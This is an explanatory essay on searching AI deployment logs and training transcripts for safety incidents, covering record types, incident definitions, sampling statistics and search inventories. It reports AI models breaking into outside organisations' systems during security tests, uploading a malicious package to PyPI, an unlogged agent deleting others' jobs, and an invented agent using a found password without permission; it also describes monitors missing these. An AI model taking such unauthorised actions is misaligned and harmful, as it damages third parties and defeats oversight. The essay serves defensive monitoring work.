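# Searching AI deployment logs and training records for safety incidents

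## The records, the incidents and how a search is measured

Companies that develop AI systems store records of what those systems do, and they sometimes search the records for harm that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 stored cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest break-ins happened in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed them.

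### What each kind of record holds

What such a search can find depends first on what the files contain. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record produced by using an AI system, from the user's prompt to the error codes. These records vary widely, and an invented case helps to tell them apart.

A small accounting firm asks an AI agent to repair a nightly report that has stopped arriving. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools such as a command line. The report draws on a payroll database that belongs to the firm's payroll supplier, and the database rejects the agent's login. The agent searches the disk, finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, logs in with it and changes a setting. The report arrives, but nobody had given the agent permission to enter the database.

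The customer conversation consists of the request and a closing message in which the agent says that the report works again and that the cause was a permissions problem. A reader would see nothing suspicious in it. Conversations are the right place to look for harm done in words, such as bad advice to someone in a crisis. They also contain the user's instructions, without which it is hard to tell what the agent had permission to do. But they are nearly useless for finding out what the agent did. Some conversations also leave no record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that this is because OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs.

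The agent transcript adds every tool call and its result, so it shows the break-in, including the search through the disk, the password and the login. It identifies the server only by a host name or a string of digits, so a reader may not be able to tell who owns it. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the transcript of an internal research model that had broken into a company's application. The monitor flagged none of the commands or their results. Anthropic suggests this may be because it is hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model had harmed anyone.

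Transcripts also vary in how much they record. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) examines a case in which GPT-Researcher, an agent application that writes research reports, retrieved poisoned text from a knowledge base. The application's log did not record concrete function calls, so the analyst had to work through the source code, starting from 1,895 candidate calls, to find the one that had brought in the text. Agents also hand parts of a task to sub-agents. If the invented agent had done so, its own transcript might contain only the words "database access restored", with the login recorded in another file. *Transect* (2026), a tool for reading long agent records, shows recorded sub-agent activity in separate lanes on a common timeline.

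An investigator probably most wants to read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. In the invented run it might contain the sentence "this is the supplier's server, but the user needs the report", which would largely settle the matter. It might equally contain "this looks like the firm's test database". In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model's chain of thought repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later took the outputs that the model had received from its tools and showed them, one at a time, to fresh instances of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly stated that the systems were real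 at about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic had written in July that its models believed the targets were part of the exercise, and it now says that it should not have made such strong claims about belief from the model's own statements. The chain of thought also affected one offline monitor, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it was shown the chain of thought and about 50 per cent when it was not.

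The accounting task could also appear in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt adjusts its later behaviour. The rollout (a transcript produced in training) would contain the same tool calls plus the score, which would be full marks because the report arrived. A rollout can therefore show what the training has been rewarding, which no customer record can. It will seldom show harm to anybody, since the payroll database in the exercise isn't real. The behaviour a search is looking for can be very rare. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable.

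Network and system logs come from the machines around the model. The firm's firewall records the time, the address of the supplier's server and the number of bytes sent each way, and the database records an administrator's login at 2.14 in the morning. These logs do not depend on the model's account of itself, and the firewall log shows that the connection went outside the firm, which the transcript left unclear. They don't show why something was done, though, and where many runs share a machine it can be hard to match an entry to a run. Anthropic conceded in July that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

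Classifier scores are the easiest of these records to search. A classifier is a model that reads a piece of text and scores how likely it is to belong to some category of harm, and a developer can sort a hundred million scores without opening a conversation. In the invented run, a classifier for cyberattacks might return 0.1 for most turns and 0.6 for the login. The score measures resemblance to an attack and has little to do with consequences. When Anthropic ran three of its cyber classifiers over the July incidents, each flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every transcript, many of them from before the model had reached the public internet. A classifier that is off leaves no scores to search, as happened with the chats in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

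Some incidents leave no record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company document of the same name, describes one such case. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it has no record to confirm this.

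### What counts as an incident

Ezell and colleagues define incidents by their outcome, as events involving AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. They also quote the OECD, whose list of harms includes injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Defining incidents by outcome suits a regulator, but it suits someone searching records less well, because the records often don't show the outcome. It works better here to define an incident more widely, as an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unauthorised action. The accounting agent's login is then an incident, even though the report was fixed and the supplier lost nothing.

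A near miss is an event that would have become an incident if something had not stopped it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appears to describe several, in which automated monitors found misconfigured test environments that models had used without compromising outside systems. The OECD's term "hazard" is broader and also covers circumstances, such as the password being in the configuration file before any agent reads it. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation, healthcare and heavy industry record near misses as well as accidents and use both to find causes.

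An ordinary failure is bad work that stays within the system's permissions. For example, an agent might call the same broken tool forty times or announce a repair that does not work. Intent does not determine whether something is an incident or an ordinary failure. The sub-agent that deleted other people's jobs may have simply made a mistake, but the deletion is still an incident because of the damage it caused.

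A flag only marks a record for closer review. The labels that *Transect* assigns, for example, describe kinds of activity, and conclusions about safety require further assessment. If someone asks a sub-agent to survey literature and it spends the run debugging, the run is still labeled as a literature survey. People can also dismiss flags too quickly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer as a result.

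These definitions are harder to apply to borderline cases. Suppose the password in the invented case is out of date and the supplier's server rejects the agent's login. This is at most a hazard under the OECD's wording. Under the wider definition, it is an incident without damage, because trying a found password on somebody else's server is already a seriously unauthorised action. If the accounting firm's own firewall had dropped the connection, it would be a near miss. The difference between the incident and the near miss is whether the action reached its target. That is somewhat arbitrary, since the model did the same thing both times, and anyone studying the model's tendencies would want to pool the two. But investigators can use a network log to check whether a connection went through, whereas they can't establish an intention from any log.

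An action with real effects can be an incident even if the model believed the setting was simulated. The PyPI package ran on 15 real machines, so the upload was an incident regardless of what the chain of thought contained. What the model believed about its surroundings bears on the cause and on how alarmed anyone should be, but it is among the hardest things to establish, as the 79 per cent figure suggests. If the definition depended on that belief, nobody could count incidents until the argument about it was over. By the same reasoning, a destructive act inside a properly sealed simulation is not an incident, though it is evidence about the model, and possibly very worrying evidence.

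Harm spread over many records is the most difficult case. For example, four runs from one account might separately compile a list of a hospital's staff, work out the format of their email addresses, draft a polite notice about expired passwords, and build a web page with a login box. Each run looks like office work, but together they form a single incident, an attempt to steal passwords. Dubois and colleagues separate signals in a single message, in a whole transcript and across a population of transcripts, and the signal here appears only across the population. A search that reads records one at a time will miss it, however good the reader is, unless somebody first joins the records by account, machine or date.

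A figure for "incidents found" means little unless the searcher says whether they counted events, runs or victims. Anthropic's three July incidents comprised six runs. Four of the runs were against the same company, and in another the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

### Looking back, monitoring and blocking

The July search was a retrospective review, a search of stored records for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, prompted by the disclosure, Anthropic began reading its own transcripts for signs of similar incidents.

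Live blocking intervenes before harm occurs. After July, Anthropic built a classifier to flag attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic, when the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Offline monitoring is a routine automated review done soon after the event, and it cannot stop anything.

The harm done by false flags differs between these methods and largely determines how sensitive each can be. A false flag from a live blocker stops a legitimate task, and Anthropic doesn't use its standard cyber classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much there. A false flag from an offline monitor wastes some of a reviewer's time. A retrospective review allows slow reading and benefits from hindsight, but it happens after the damage is done and can cover only the records that were kept.

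One method does not substitute for another. Anthropic replayed its incidents through a blocker from Claude Code, its programming product, and through an offline monitor. The blocker would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. The monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5. It would probably have caught the internal model, but only because that model described the harm.

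### Coverage, recall, precision and prevalence

Four ratios describe how well a search did. In the invented example below, a developer holds 1,250,000 records and runs a filter over a million of them.

| Records | Show an incident | Show none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Searched, not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Never searched | 50 | 249,950 | 250,000 |
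| All | 150 | 1,249,850 | 1,250,000 |

Coverage is the share of all relevant records that the search examines, here 80 per cent. Recall is the share of true incidents in the searched records that the search finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged records that show true incidents, here 90 out of 10,089, or a little under 0.9 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all records that show an incident, here 150 out of 1,250,000, or 12 in every 100,000.

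A search can have high recall on the records it covers and still miss incidents in the rest. In the table, the filter found 90 per cent of the incidents in the records it searched but only 60 per cent of all incidents, because the quarter-million unsearched records had twice the incident rate. Anthropic had a similar problem. Its July scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was found in them in August, when staff assembled files for an outside investigation. By then, the office of US Rep. Casar had sent a letter asking which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Routine monitoring can cover a far smaller share of records. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the sampled share at 0.2 per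 cent for the area in which the cyber incidents occurred. If the sampling was random, any one run had a one in 500 chance of being included.

The precision figure looks like a broken filter, and it is not one. The filter in the table finds nine incidents in ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless records; it is right about 99 per cent of everything it reads. (A filter that flagged nothing would be right about 99.99 per cent, so accuracy of this kind is no guide.) The trouble is that 1 per cent of a very large number of harmless records swamps 90 per cent of a tiny number of incidents. If *p* is the prevalence among the searched records, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless records that the filter flags by mistake, then

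precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *r* still at 0.9 and *f* at 0.01, nearly half the flags are true when one record in 100 shows an incident. At one in 10,000, as in the searched part of the table, about one flag in 112 is true, and at one in a million, about one in 11,000. For half the flags to be true at one in a million, the developer would have to cut mistaken flags to roughly one per million harmless records, and I doubt that any reader of ambiguous text, human or machine, makes so few mistakes.

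Actual incident rates are even lower. Six of 141,006 runs were incident runs, or about one in 23,500. In the scan of roughly 481 million transcripts that followed, Anthropic knew of seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts in that scan would have produced some 4.8 million false flags.

Seven is also only the number that somebody found. In a real search, the 10 in the table's second row is unknown, so a searcher can't compute recall from the flags alone. Careful searchers therefore word a clean result cautiously. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote after an initial scan of its own tests that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To say more, a searcher has to open some of the records that the filter did not flag, as Dubois and colleagues advise for any scanner that reports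 only its detections.

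## What a random sample finds and what it misses

The simplest way to choose which records to open is uniform random sampling, which gives every stored record the same chance of selection. Nobody has to build a filter or decide what an incident looks like first, but a random sample catches a rare incident only by luck.

### The chance of catching a rare incident

Suppose an archive holds *k* incident records and a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the whole. (Here *f* is the sampled share, not the rate of mistaken flags in the precision formula.) Each incident record stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* of them stay out with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore about

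1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The word "about" is needed because the draws are not quite independent. If one incident record is left out of the sample, each of the others is slightly more likely to be included. With a handful of incidents among millions of records, this makes no practical difference.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports seven known incident runs among roughly 481 million transcripts. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of them, or 4.8 million transcripts, would have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the seven, since 0.99^7 is about 0.93. For a 95 per cent chance, the sampled fraction *f* would have to be 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35 per cent, which is 168 million transcripts.

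A sample that includes one incident run can still miss other incidents. Four of the seven incident runs, all by Claude Opus 4.7, belong to one incident, and the other three incidents were single runs. To find all four incidents, the sample must include all three single runs and at least one of the four Opus runs, which has a probability of about *f*³ × (1 − (1 − *f*)⁴).

| Share sampled | Transcripts read | Chance of at least one incident run | Chance of finding all four incidents |
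|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 million | 7% | 1 in 25 million |
| 10% | 48 million | 52% | 0.03% |
| 35% | 168 million | 95% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 385 million | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 98.3% | 473 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

The sample that is nearly certain to include at least one of the four incidents would, on average, include fewer than two. To be 95 per cent sure of finding all four, a reviewer would have to read nearly all the records.

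A 1 per cent random sample has a 3.9 per cent chance of catching the Opus 4.7 incident and a 1 per cent chance of catching each of the others, because incidents that leave more records are more likely to be sampled. How many records an incident leaves has little to do with how bad it was. Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, the incident that most concerns Anthropic, was one run.

The formula depends on the fraction of the archive read, not on the archive's size, so sampling a smaller archive takes less reading if the incidents are likely to be there. Six of the seven runs were among the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July because Claude could have reached the internet in them. A 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of those six requires reading 39 per cent of that set, or about 55,000 transcripts instead of 168 million. Reading the entire set would take about 3 per cent of the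 work of a 1 per cent sample of the larger archive, but it would miss the seventh run, from January, which was not in the set.

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every incident in the records they read. If the reviewer's recall is *r*, *fr* replaces *f*. A reviewer who recognises half of the incidents needs to read 70 per cent of the 481 million transcripts, rather than 35 per cent, for the same 95 per cent chance.

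A random sample is even less likely to catch harm that is spread over several records. A 1 per cent sample of runs has a one in 100 million chance of including all four of the runs that each look like office work but together make up an attempt to steal a hospital's passwords. If all four belong to one account, and the reviewer draws 1 per cent of accounts and reads everything in each, the chance rises to one in 100. Whether the reviewer samples runs, accounts, machines or days can therefore matter more than the sampling rate.

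### When the sample contains no incident

Most samples of this kind will come back clean, so it is worth being exact about what a clean sample means. Let *p* again stand for the prevalence. One random record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random records are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the prevalence, the less likely a clean sample becomes. A reasonable upper limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

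(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, when *n* random records contain no incident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the prevalence is about 3/*n*. The 99 per cent upper bound is about 4.6/*n*. The rule comes from solving the detection formula for the prevalence instead of the chance of finding an incident.

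The rule is best known in medicine, where the Canadian statistician Hanley stated it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a blood-vessel injury that had cost a patient a limb or their life, but the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The higher limit corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, which is too few to show that the surgeons were safe, but it is not evidence that they were more dangerous than the others.

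AI developers have far more records than surgeons have patients, so the same upper bound on prevalence allows for far more undiscovered incidents. A clean random sample of 10,000 transcripts, meaning one with no incidents, puts the prevalence at no more than 3 in 10,000. An archive of 481 million could then still contain up to 144,000 incident transcripts. After a clean 1 per cent sample, or 4.8 million transcripts, it could still contain about 300. When the sample is a small fraction *f* of the archive, the upper bound on the number of incident records is about 3/*f*, whatever the size of the archive. A 1 per cent sample of Anthropic's archive would miss all seven known runs 93 times in 100, so a company in the same position could truthfully report a clean sample of several million transcripts even though its models had broken into four sets of outside systems.

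A behaviour may therefore still occur often even when a sample puts a low upper bound on its rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may still occur thousands of times a day, which implies billions of responses daily. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a developer would have to read three million responses and find no instance of the behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events developers never saw in testing before release are likely to become prominent once the public uses the model.

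A developer that samples *n* records at random and finds no incidents can put an upper limit on the share of records, in the archive and period it sampled, that show an incident its reviewer would have recognised. If the reviewer recognises only half of all incidents, the limit on the share showing any incident doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. These limits hold only if the sample is properly random. The 10,000 most recent transcripts are not a random sample of the year, and 10,000 transcripts from one customer are little evidence about the others. A clean sample also doesn't support claims about records that nobody kept, or about the next model, which may behave differently.

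Meta estimates how often Facebook and Instagram users see content that breaks its rules, and it reports the results with about the right amount of caution. For the more common violations it gives a range, such as 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. For very rare ones it gives only an upper limit and explains that it cannot say how far below the limit the true figure lies. One example is its limit of 0.04 per cent for terrorist propaganda, which is the limit the rule of three would give for a sample of 7,500 views with no violations. Meta also warns that a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in such a limit may not reflect any real change.

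### Sampling some records more heavily

A reviewer who suspects that incidents cluster in certain places can read more records from those places while still sampling the rest. This method, stratified sampling, divides the archive into parts called strata and samples each at its own rate. Meta uses it for some violations. For example, if people saw more violating content in Facebook's Groups than in its main feed, Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

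The resulting pile of findings is lopsided on purpose, so a plain count of it would give a wrong estimate for the archive. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. If record *i* had a probability π*ᵢ* of entering the sample, each incident found counts as 1/π*ᵢ* incidents, and the estimated total is

*T* = Σ 1/π*ᵢ*, summed over the incident records found.

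An incident record with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten in the estimate, representing itself and nine similar records that probably were not selected. Over many possible samples, it adds 10 to the estimate one time in ten and nothing the other nine times, so it adds exactly 1 on average. Every other incident record with a chance of selection above zero also adds 1 on average when weighted this way, so the estimate's average equals the total number of such records.

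Suppose a developer stores 10 million transcripts, of which 100,000 come from security tests that might have had internet access. It can afford to read about 20,000. It reads one in ten of the security tests and one in 1,000 of everything else, with these results:

| Stratum | Transcripts | Read | Incident records found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests | 100,000 | 10,000 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
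| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 9,900 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 19,900 | 7 | | 1,060 |

Without the weights, seven findings in 19,900 readings would suggest about 3,500 incident records in the archive, more than three times the corrected figure.

The estimate in the table is weak because nearly all of the 1,060 comes from a single transcript. With a count of one, the usual 95 per cent interval for the larger stratum is about 25 to 5,600 incident records. If the reviewer had not happened to draw that transcript, the estimate would have been 60, but the rule of three would still have allowed up to 3,000 more incident records outside the security tests. A developer that published "an estimated 60" in that case, without the 3,000, would badly mislead its readers.

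Stratification makes a sample more likely to catch incidents in some parts of the archive and less likely to catch them in others. Suppose the archive holds 60 incident records among the security tests and 1,000 elsewhere. A uniform sample of 19,900 would have an 11 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 60, while the stratified sample has a 99.8 per cent chance. For the other 1,000, the chance of catching at least one falls from 86 to 63 per cent. Stratifying is worthwhile if the security tests hold the incidents that matter most, but someone has to judge that before anyone has read the records.

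Stratified sampling is a coarse form of sampling with unequal probabilities. A finer form gives each record its own probability, usually based on a classifier score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest. Each day the system samples posts with a probability that rises with their number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and each label is weighted by one over the post's probability of selection. The risk score is used only to select posts, not to label them. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking posts a chance of selection, and posts that don't have a score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median.

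Across three policy areas, this produced 6 to 11.4 times as many violating posts per label as sampling by views alone. If a similar gain made each incident run six times as likely to be selected, a 1 per cent sample of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would have a 35 per cent chance of containing at least one of the seven. With an elevenfold gain, the chance would be 56 per cent. The gain may well not carry over, because Pinterest's violations are probably much more common than one in 69 million, and its classifiers have had plenty of examples to learn from. A classifier that scores every security test as dangerous would do little to separate real break-ins from exercises.

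If the scores are poor, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but it is less precise. An incident that a classifier rates as harmless might have a one in 100,000 chance of selection, and if selected, it adds 100,000 to the estimate. To warn users of this imprecision, the Pinterest system reports an effective sample size, (Σ*a*)²/Σ*a*², where *a* is the weight each sampled item carries in the estimate. In the sample from the invented archive, 10,000 transcripts carry a weight of 10 and 9,900 carry a weight of 1,000, so the effective sample size is about 10,100. This means that for measuring something unrelated to the strata, the 19,900 transcripts give only about as much precision as 10,100 drawn uniformly.

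Weighting the sampled records cannot correct for records that had no chance of being selected. If a developer leaves a set of records off the list it samples from, as happened with the transcripts that Anthropic's July search missed, the estimate will not reflect any incidents in that set.

Labelling errors also remain after weighting. Dobi and colleagues give an optional correction, which subtracts the labeller's false-positive rate from the measured prevalence, then divides by the difference between its recall and that rate. This works well for common violations but is less reliable for rare ones. With a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a measured prevalence of 1.05 per cent corrects to 0.056 per cent. But if the false-positive rate is really 1.05 per cent, the corrected prevalence is zero, and few validation sets are large enough to tell those two rates apart. For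 rare incidents, it is safer to have a person check every positive label before it enters the estimate. This removes most false positives, so the remaining labelling errors are mainly missed incidents.

### What random samples do well

A uniform sample works best for common behaviour. If agents report fixes that don't work in 5 per cent of runs, 2,000 random transcripts will give an estimate of roughly 4 to 6 per cent, whether the archive holds one million records or 481 million. The sample will also include about a hundred examples to read, which are often more useful than the percentage.

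Random sampling can also find rarer behaviour if it keeps happening. If a tendency produces ten incident records a day, a 1 per cent daily sample has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one within 30 days. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding recurring problems than a serious incident that happened only once.

A random sample also requires no guess about what an incident looks like. A search for public internet addresses will not find a model that falsifies its test results, and a classifier trained on last year's attacks may give a new kind a low score. A random sample includes both in proportion to how often they occur, so it can easily miss very rare ones. Neither users nor models can lower a transcript's chance of selection by changing its wording. For the same reasons, random sampling is a good check on other methods, including when a reviewer samples the records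 that a filter excluded.

A small random sample takes little work. A team can have an AI reviewer read 2,000 transcripts and people check the doubtful ones, without building anything first. When the records are customers' conversations, a small sample also intrudes on fewer people. Drawing 2,000 conversations from 100 million means reading one in 50,000, and random selection does not single anyone out. Sampling by risk score loses part of this advantage because it mostly selects people whose conversations look risky, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a student learning how break-ins work.

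## Which records are searched, and in what order

Sampling and filtering cover only the records they are applied to, so the people running a search have to decide which stores of records to include (coverage) and which records reviewers read first and how closely (priority). It helps to treat these decisions separately, because a developer that misjudges priority finds an incident late, while one that leaves out a whole store may never find it, and the results won't show the omission.

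### The transcripts that the July search missed

In July Anthropic wanted to read every cybersecurity test run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Choosing runs by whether the test's description allowed internet access would have missed all four incidents now known. In each of them, the model was told in its prompt that it had no access, but a misconfigured environment provided it anyway.

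Anthropic (2026) says it relied on an agentic search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent runs queries, looks at the results and decides where to look next, instead of working through a complete list. The 141,006 transcripts assembled this way did not include a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access.

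Anthropic did not notice the missing set until August, when it was assembling transcripts for METR, whose independent investigation would also cover runs from outside the period of the known incidents. A scan of the set found the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this incident was no more severe than the other three, but it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

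An agentic search is good at finding examples quickly but much worse at showing that none are left, because the agent has no total to compare its results with, and a set that is 95 per cent complete looks the same as a full one. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents, so it might have worked better to start with a list of every run of every test that partner had built, which would have included the January run. Anthropic's later scan of 481 million transcripts required less judgement about what to include because it covered whole stores, such as everything from its Frontier Red Team.

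### Eleven months without flags

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers. Anthropic does this partly through outside vendors, on what it calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web, citing the company's August risk report, reports that those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms until April 2026. Over that period, about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges on the platforms. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of them.

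The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. The list of flags was empty because the classifiers were not working, but anyone who looked only at the flags could not have distinguished this from a period when nothing happened.

Because Anthropic had kept conversations, it could have Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations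 contained material with both legitimate and harmful uses.

This result is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic believes that a red-teaming job would have been enough for a malicious contractor, presumably because the work involves asking for dangerous information. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 30 is still consistent with misuse in up to about a tenth of the 378 transcripts, or about 35. Anthropic is also reassured that most of the conversations were short, but 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average nearly 2,700 each, and a patient person could spread one project over many short conversations. Ruling that out would require grouping the conversations by contractor before reading them.

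The gap also affected what the company told the public. In February, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time classifiers among its protections. The company has since acknowledged that the report did not consider the feedback platforms. It now rates the risk in February as low rather than very low, and thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had assumed.

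### What an inventory needs to contain

Both failures began because somebody did not know what a store contained or what had happened to its records. An inventory lists the stores with enough detail about each to prevent this. The entries below are based on past problems at Anthropic.

| Entry for each store | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| The models, dates and kinds of task it covers | The July search missed runs from January |
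| The team, partner or vendor that produced the records | One partner had built the tests in all four incidents |
| What the models could reach, and how somebody checked | The prompts said there was no internet access |
| Which classifiers and monitors ran, with proof that they worked | The biological classifiers were off for 11 months |
| Which accounts and keys could produce records in it | Contractors obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work |
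| Which people and agents leave no record | An unlogged agent deleted other people's jobs |
| Who is responsible for it | Teams disagreed about who maintained a filter on training data |
| Whether the search included it, and if not, why | Nobody had listed what the July search left out |

The contractors' key shows why job descriptions are a poor guide to what a store contains. An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a flaw in the same feedback platforms, which a few contractors had used to access several models. The flaw exposed Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. A list of the models that contractors worked with would not have included Mythos Preview.

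An inventory can have all these entries and still be incomplete, so the developer needs to check it against a separate count. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the engineering lessons of the August document, recommends that an independent service write a receipt for each request before the request goes through. The developer can later match the receipts against the records. Suppose it has receipts for 10 million runs in a month but only 9.6 million transcripts. Some of the 400,000 runs without transcripts may belong to customers whose contracts forbid storage, but the developer needs to explain the rest.

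Matching counts would not have revealed the omission of the January run, because Anthropic had stored it. A developer can find that sort of omission only by dividing all its stores into those it searched and those it left out, and checking that the two groups add up to the total. A colleague can then review the omitted stores and ask about any that look odd. Counts would not have exposed the silent biological classifiers either, since the conversations were all there. For this problem, the essay recommends testing filters from time to time with known violations. One planted request on a feedback platform in the summer of 2025 would probably have been enough to expose the failure.

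Anthropic has a more ambitious aim, an "eyes on everything" state in which it gathers the logs of all critical AI development in one place and has AI analyse them. The blogger thezvi (2026), who quotes this aim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company is close to it. Even then, somebody would have to decide which activities count as critical, and in February the feedback platforms would not have been included.

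### A score for what to read first

Once the stores are known, reviewers still cannot read everything with equal care. A simple way to rank records is to estimate how much good a reading would do for each minute it takes:

priority = *P* × *S* × *V* / *C*.

Reviewers read records in order of *P* × *S* × *V* / *C*, highest first. *P* is the probability that the record shows an incident, judged before anyone reads it. *S* is how severe the incident would be. *V* is the share of the harm, including harm from likely repeats, that finding the incident now would prevent. *C* is the reading time in minutes. Because reviewers have limited hours, dividing by *C* lets them prevent the most expected harm in the time available, as long as no single record takes up a large part of it.

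Severity must be scored on a common scale. In this example, an unauthorised action that damages nothing scores 1, serious harm to one person scores 50, and the loss of a company's data or weeks of its work scores 200. All five records and their numbers are invented.

| Record | *P* | *S* | *V* | *C* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer conversation with someone who may be in crisis | 0.05 | 50 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 |
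| Last night's agent run on a training cluster, with permission checks off | 0.01 | 200 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Accounting agent's run, in which a filter noticed a password | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| January security test that contacted a public internet address | 0.02 | 200 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.01 |
| Agent run that reformatted a spreadsheet | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.00001 |

The accounting run is by far the most likely to show an incident, but it comes third because the incident would be minor and the run takes a while to read. A reviewer who sorted only by a classifier's probability would read it first, while the person in crisis waited.

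The January test's fourth place is more troubling, since the real break-ins happened in security tests. It ranks low partly because it is old, so much of the harm has already happened, but mainly because it takes two hours to read. Two hours is not an exaggeration, since Anthropic's incident runs each contained between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. But a reviewer can learn something without reading the whole run. Suppose a six-minute look at the commands around the outside connection would reveal an incident four times in five. The expected benefit falls by a fifth and the reading time by 95 per cent, so the test's priority rises from 0.01 to 0.16 and it moves into second place. The score therefore works better when it ranks possible readings (a quick look at this run, a full reading of that one) than when it ranks records.

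The order is only as reliable as these numbers, which are all guesses. If the accounting run were twice as likely to show an incident and the cluster run half as likely, the two would swap places. But no reasonable adjustment would raise the spreadsheet to their level. A developer can trust a score like this to sort records into a few broad groups, but should give little weight to the order within a group.

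### Unlikely catastrophes and unexamined records

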